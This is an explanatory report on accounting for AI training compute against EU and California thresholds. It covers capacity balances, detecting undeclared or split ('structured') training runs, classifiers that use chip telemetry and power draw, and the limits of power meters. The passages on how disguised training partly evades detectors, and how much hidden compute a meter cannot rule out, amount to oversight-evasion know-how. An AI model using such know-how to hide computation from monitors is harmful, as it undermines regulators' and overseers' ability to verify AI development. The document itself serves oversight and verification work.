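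4. **Review before the crossing.** If training pauses for the review, it can start at 8.6×10^25. If training continues for the two weeks of a review, at full speed on 25,000 chips, it uses another 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so the review would have to start at 7.4×10^25.
5. **Correct afterwards.** Compare the final total with the chips' counters and record the reason for every change. A mistake in a shared formula probably affects the company's other models too, so the developer should recalculate their totals.

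The central estimate should be the developer's best guess throughout. Erben and colleagues recommend some assumptions that deliberately overestimate computation, such as using the peak rate of the smallest number format on a shared chip. If a developer builds several of these into its total and then adds a safety margin, it allows for the same uncertainty twice and can no longer tell what risk of missing a threshold crossing it has accepted.

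On a literal reading of the two-week rule, a provider that discovers in June that its model crossed the threshold in March has already missed the deadline, even if it notifies the Commission the same day.

### Needless reviews and missed ones

A wider margin prevents more missed crossings but causes more needless reviews. If a needless review costs R and a missed crossing costs M, a review is worth starting when the chance of a crossing is greater than

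R ÷ (R + M).

A limit of 5 per cent therefore implies that a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a needless review. If the two were equally bad, the developer could wait until the estimate reached the threshold.

In the EU, failing to notice that a training run has crossed a threshold has become more expensive for providers. The Commission can now fine them up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and restrict access to their models (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

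A hypothetical company with a turnover of $10 billion and a model near the EU's threshold would face a maximum fine of $300 million. Leaving 25,000 chips idle during a two-week review would cost it about $17 million, at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. The fine is about 18 times as large as the cost of the pause. If the company were certain to receive that fine, this ratio would justify a limit close to 5 per cent.

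The fine is not certain, and a smaller expected fine would justify a narrower margin. But the fine leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do if nobody tested it in time, which the threshold is meant to prevent. Losses from a pause are also easier to reduce than losses from a missed crossing, because the scheduler can give the chips to other jobs. If the company lost only a tenth of the value of the chips' time, a chance of crossing below 1 per cent would be enough to justify a review. But needless reviews also occupy the people who test models and may teach engineers to ignore warnings.

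Better measurement is often the easiest first step. If the checks at the 70 per cent warning reduced the error from 10 to 5 per cent and left the estimates unchanged, the chance that Assistant was over the threshold would fall from 19 to 4 per cent for the estimate of 9.2×10^25, and the developer could skip the review under its own 5 per cent limit. If the rule counts synthetic data, the estimate is 9.6×10^25 and the chance would still be 20 per cent, so Assistant would need the review anyway.

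## Finding computation that no declared run explains

A developer can measure every declared run to within 5 per cent and still miss an undeclared one, because each total includes only jobs that someone has already linked to a run. To find undeclared runs, the developer has to start from all the computation its chips could have done and subtract what it can explain.

A team can leave a run undeclared without meaning to hide it, for example by using an old script that attaches no run identifier or by starting a trial that grows before anyone registers it.

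### The capacity balance

For any period,

capacity = declared runs + other known uses + idle time + unattributed compute.

Unattributed compute is the capacity left after subtracting declared training runs and other known uses, such as experiments, tests and answering customers. Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period.

Suppose the example run's developer has 100,000 chips of the same kind. In 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours. If every chip worked at the example run's rate, they would perform

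100,000 × (7.776×10^6) × (4×10^14) = 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

The figures in the table are invented.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Declared runs | 118.8 million | 55% |
| Other known uses | 75.6 million | 35% |
| Idle time | 10.8 million | 5% |
| Unattributed compute | 10.8 million | 5% |
| Capacity | 216 million | 100% |

The unexplained 5 per cent equals 5,000 chips working for the whole 90 days. At the example run's rate, they would perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, enough to train a whole model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in the same period would take about 32 per cent of capacity, which would be hard to overlook.

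A much smaller gap can still matter for the 10^26 threshold. If 5 per cent of capacity went unexplained every quarter, the total would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months, so the developer should carry the unattributed total forward instead of resetting it each quarter. The unexplained computation may also have gone into an existing model. Assistant, at 9.6×10^25 FLOP including its synthetic data, is only 4×10^24 FLOP below the threshold, or 1.3 per cent of what the cluster can do in 90 days.

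The balance works best if the developer keeps it in chip-hours and converts only the remainder to operations, because errors in the other entries all end up in the remainder. At the example run's rate, the declared runs in the table performed 1.7×10^26 FLOP, and a 10 per cent error in that estimate would be larger than the gap the developer is looking for. The scheduler's chip-hours are much more exact. The developer can use the chips' counters to measure how many operations the unexplained chip-hours represent. Without counters, 10.8 million chip-hours could represent anything from almost no computation to 3.9×10^25 FLOP, the total at the chips' peak rate.

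The capacity figure should come from purchase records and rental contracts. If it came from the scheduler, any cluster outside the scheduler's control would be missing from both sides of the balance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the capacity a developer uses can differ from what it owns, so rented chips need particular care. Idle time should come from telemetry. If the scheduler lists a chip as free but telemetry shows that its tensor cores are active, those hours should be counted as unattributed compute.

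Outsiders can't do this calculation very precisely. Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so the research group often has to model capacity from power supply and spending. A capacity estimate 5 per cent too low would hide the whole gap in the example.

### Ranking and grouping unlabelled jobs

The developer can begin by sorting the unlabelled jobs by chip-hours and investigating the largest. On the example run's chips, a job with fewer than 27,800 chip-hours cannot have reached even 10^23 FLOP. But several small jobs may belong to one run, so the developer should group related jobs before setting any aside.

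As in the matching procedure, the strongest link between two jobs is a checkpoint that one wrote and the other continued from. A shared starting checkpoint is weaker evidence, since every product built on a popular base model has one. A shared user is weak evidence when the user is a service account, and shared code is weak evidence when hundreds of jobs run the company's standard training program. Several weak links together can be convincing, such as when one person's jobs use the same unusual settings and each starts minutes after the previous one ends.

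Suppose 70 of the unlabelled jobs form a chain of checkpoints, and each job used 50,000 chip-hours. At the example run's rate, each job performed 7.2×10^22 FLOP, which is below the lowest legal threshold, but together they performed 5×10^24 FLOP.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a similar check for cloud companies. Compute structuring means dividing or altering training work to avoid regulation, much as people split bank transfers to avoid reporting rules. Their procedure has two stages:

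1. **Sort the jobs.** The cloud company compares each job's total operations, operations per second and data rate between servers with three cut-offs. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two counts as potential training, and a job below all three counts as something else. If the customer declares that a job is training, the company accepts that.
2. **Add up the possible training jobs.** For every stretch of time, the company adds together one customer's jobs that ran one after another. It also adds jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the sum or its rate per second is above a limit, someone inspects the customer's work.

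Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of 10^24 operations for a single job when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that parts of a larger run still receive attention. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that these companies know who their customers are and may share reports with one another or a regulator.

Seferis and Fist argue that the procedure should work but do not test it on real jobs, so its accuracy and rate of false alarms have not been measured. They consider extra inspections acceptable because so few companies would face them. A bigger problem for a large developer is that the procedure adds up the computation of consecutive jobs without any evidence that they trained the same model. The whole example cluster can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so the sum would exceed the limit almost constantly. A developer needs the checkpoint links to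 separate one model's jobs from another's, and unlike a cloud company, it is free to inspect them.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less optimistic about work that runs on several companies' clouds at once, which it describes as difficult to detect unless the companies share information. Network traffic is also becoming a weaker clue, because some training methods now need little communication. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist agree that their method would fail if frontier training came to need almost no communication between sites. A developer checking its own work at least has the bills and job records from all of its cloud suppliers.

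### Comparing labels with activity

Some of the missing computation may be recorded under the wrong label, in which case the balance will look complete. The developer can test labels by checking the number of operations per active parameter per token, which is about two for inference and six for training. If the chips' counters show about six for a job labelled as inference, either the job was training or the token count is wrong.

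When token counts are missing, the pattern of the chips' activity can help identify the type of job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes early programs for this, called classifiers, which reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Their data covered more than 3,000 jobs but few kinds of hardware, and four studies from 2026 go further.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulations and video processing, then trained a classifier on half-minute stretches of the readings.

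Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They tested 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly each time the program updates the weights. The dip occurs because the chip is moving data in and out of memory during the update.

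Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current into one H200, but fitted the detector only to permitted work (inference and idling), so it needed no examples of training. The detector raised an alarm when the current looked different from that of permitted work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for large training runs and simulates the power use of a whole site. These runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and the detector follows this cycle even when its speed drifts. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

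| Study | Tested on | Training found | False alarms | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.9% | 3.06% | 43–87% found |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary recordings, one chip | 97% of all work sorted correctly | Included in the 97% | 48–88% found, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, one chip | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows found |
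| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site, five-minute observations | At least 96% | 1% | At least 87% of runs found over a day |

These are strong results, but a small rate of false alarms becomes a large number of them on a big cluster. Suppose a developer has 10,000 jobs labelled as inference, and 100 of them are really training. If the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured held for whole jobs, their classifier would flag 99 of the training jobs and 303 of the others, so only a quarter of the flagged jobs would be training. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 alarms a day. (The rate itself is very uncertain, because it comes from a single alarm.)

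A developer can reduce false alarms by checking whether the chips in a job show the same pattern. A training job on 1,000 chips should show it on nearly all of them, while random errors should be scattered. Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training on several GPUs at least 99.6 per cent of the time, partly because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more information. Their largest machines had eight GPUs, so this is only indirect evidence about clusters of thousands.

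The detectors also need regular testing. In one of Kimpson's trials, the recordings used to fit the detector left out idling, and the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. Such a mistake is easy to notice. In another trial, the fitting recordings again left out idling, but the recordings used to set the alarm level included it. The detector then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Kimpson proposes running known training from time to time to check that the alarm goes off.

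The site-wide result is weaker evidence about the 5 per cent gap than the figures in the table might suggest. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, one large run accounted for nine tenths of the peak power of the AI work, and the comparison was with a site that mostly served customers. A developer trains declared models at its site all the time, so detecting training there would not reveal an undeclared run, and an extra run on 5,000 chips would be a small part of the signal. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger the detector.

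A classifier can contradict a label such as "inference", but it cannot identify the model. Even when it classifies the activity correctly, it can miss computation that counts, such as generating rollouts or synthetic data. A developer therefore still has to find out where a job's output went.

### What to do with a finding

The inquiry should start with the job's owner (the person who submitted it or, if it ran under a service account, the team that asked for the work). The owner should explain what the job was for, which checkpoint it started from and what happened to the output. Someone outside the team should check these answers against the checkpoints and telemetry, since people misremember what they ran months ago.

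In the example, the developer sorts its 10.8 million unattributed chip-hours into four groups. All the findings are invented.

| Group | Chip-hours | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 jobs linked by checkpoints | 3.5 million | A team continued training Assistant | New total and a review |
| One service account's jobs | 4.0 million | The service answered customers | Moves to other known uses |
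| Jobs from an old script | 2.3 million | Small trial models, later discarded | Receives an entry in the run register |
| About 6,000 small jobs | 1.0 million | None found | Remains unattributed |

The 70 linked jobs used only 5×10^24 FLOP, but they started from Assistant's weights. The resulting model's total is therefore 9.6×10^25 + 0.5×10^25 = 1.01×10^26 FLOP, which passed the 10^26 threshold without a review. The developer should stop training and using the new weights until it has completed the review. It should also record both when the model crossed the threshold, which was during the 56th job, and when someone noticed. If the developer had looked only at the size of the jobs, it might have prioritized the service account, which used more chip-hours.

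Counting rules differ on how to treat discarded experiments, so findings like the trial models need to be classified before they change any total. The developer should leave the original job records unchanged and enter each correction separately, with its date and evidence, so that an auditor can tell a corrected mistake from a change made to suit the developer.

The developer can reasonably leave some jobs unexplained if those jobs, even at peak speed, could not have carried any of its models past the model's next threshold. At their peak rate, the chips could have performed at most 3.6×10^24 FLOP in the remaining million chip-hours. Assistant was 4×10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so these jobs could not have pushed it over, leaving aside the error in Assistant's own total. The developer may have to search for longer if several models are near a threshold.

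### Checks by outsiders

All of these checks use the developer's own records, which an outsider may not trust. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would work on a company that controls its own chips only if the hardware protected the readings from tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy. Inspectors could also install their own power meters.

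A power meter cannot replace the capacity balance, however, because the amount of energy needed for one operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the relation

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where overhead includes cooling and the power an idle chip uses. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter shows. Even if an inspector knows how many operations the company declared, the amount of energy they should have taken is therefore uncertain. The same reading might leave room for further work of up to

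(uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation.

Undeclared work must also fit into the machine time that declared work leaves free, so the limit is the smaller of the two amounts. Kimpson and colleagues use measurements on A100 chips to calculate the most hidden computation that a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machines could do at their peak rate in the declared number format. The last column applies their shares to the invented cluster of 100,000 chips, which could perform 7.8×10^26 FLOP at peak in 90 days.

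| What the inspector has | Share of peak capacity | Example cluster, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared work, worst case | 1.16 | 9.0×10^26 FLOP |
| The strictest set of extra conditions, including rerunning the declared work | 0.059 | 4.6×10^25 FLOP |

The worst-case share can exceed 1 because chips work faster in shorter number formats than in the declared one. This limit is deliberately cautious, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. Even under the strictest conditions, a meter in the example could not rule out an undeclared model trained with more than four times the EU's threshold, though it could rule out one of 10^26 FLOP trained from scratch in that period.

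Erben and colleagues treat verifying declared totals and finding undeclared runs as separate tasks. They discuss agreement between measurement methods, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of large clusters. Comparing the hardware and model methods can expose a wrong total, but only for a declared run. A whistleblower could name an undeclared model and the team that trained it, though a regulator cannot count on one coming forward. Monitoring a cluster could reveal unexplained use of a large block of chips. The regulator would still need checkpoint records to learn which model the chips had trained.

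Published company-wide figures are much coarser. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computation for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research about 12 per cent.

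Like any company-wide total, these percentages contain no information about individual models, and rounding alone could hide a small one. In a week, the example cluster can perform 2.4×10^25 FLOP at the example run's rate, so half a percentage point is 1.2×10^23 FLOP, more than the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model. Checking a long run would also require many weekly figures that all use the same definitions.

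Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If that access includes job logs and checkpoint records, an evaluator could choose an unlabelled job and trace it to a model, which cannot be done using published percentages alone.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington, published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on how to put California's law into practice. The report describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. This could expose a false statement about a declared run if officials obtained the records behind it. It is weaker against an undeclared run, because the company has made no claim to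 check. To find such a run, officials would have to ask the company to account for all of its computing capacity.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, is still a proposal. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, it would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide computing resources between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The state's emergency services office could also limit the computation that developers use to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the limits every quarter.

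Monthly reports would make it harder for a company to leave much of its capacity unexplained, if the verifier compares the three categories with an independent figure for capacity. But a company could correctly report an undeclared training run's computation as research and development without revealing that the model exists. The verifier would learn more if the report had a separate line for unattributed compute. The verifier could then sample the largest jobs in every category, including labeled ones, and trace each to the checkpoint it produced.
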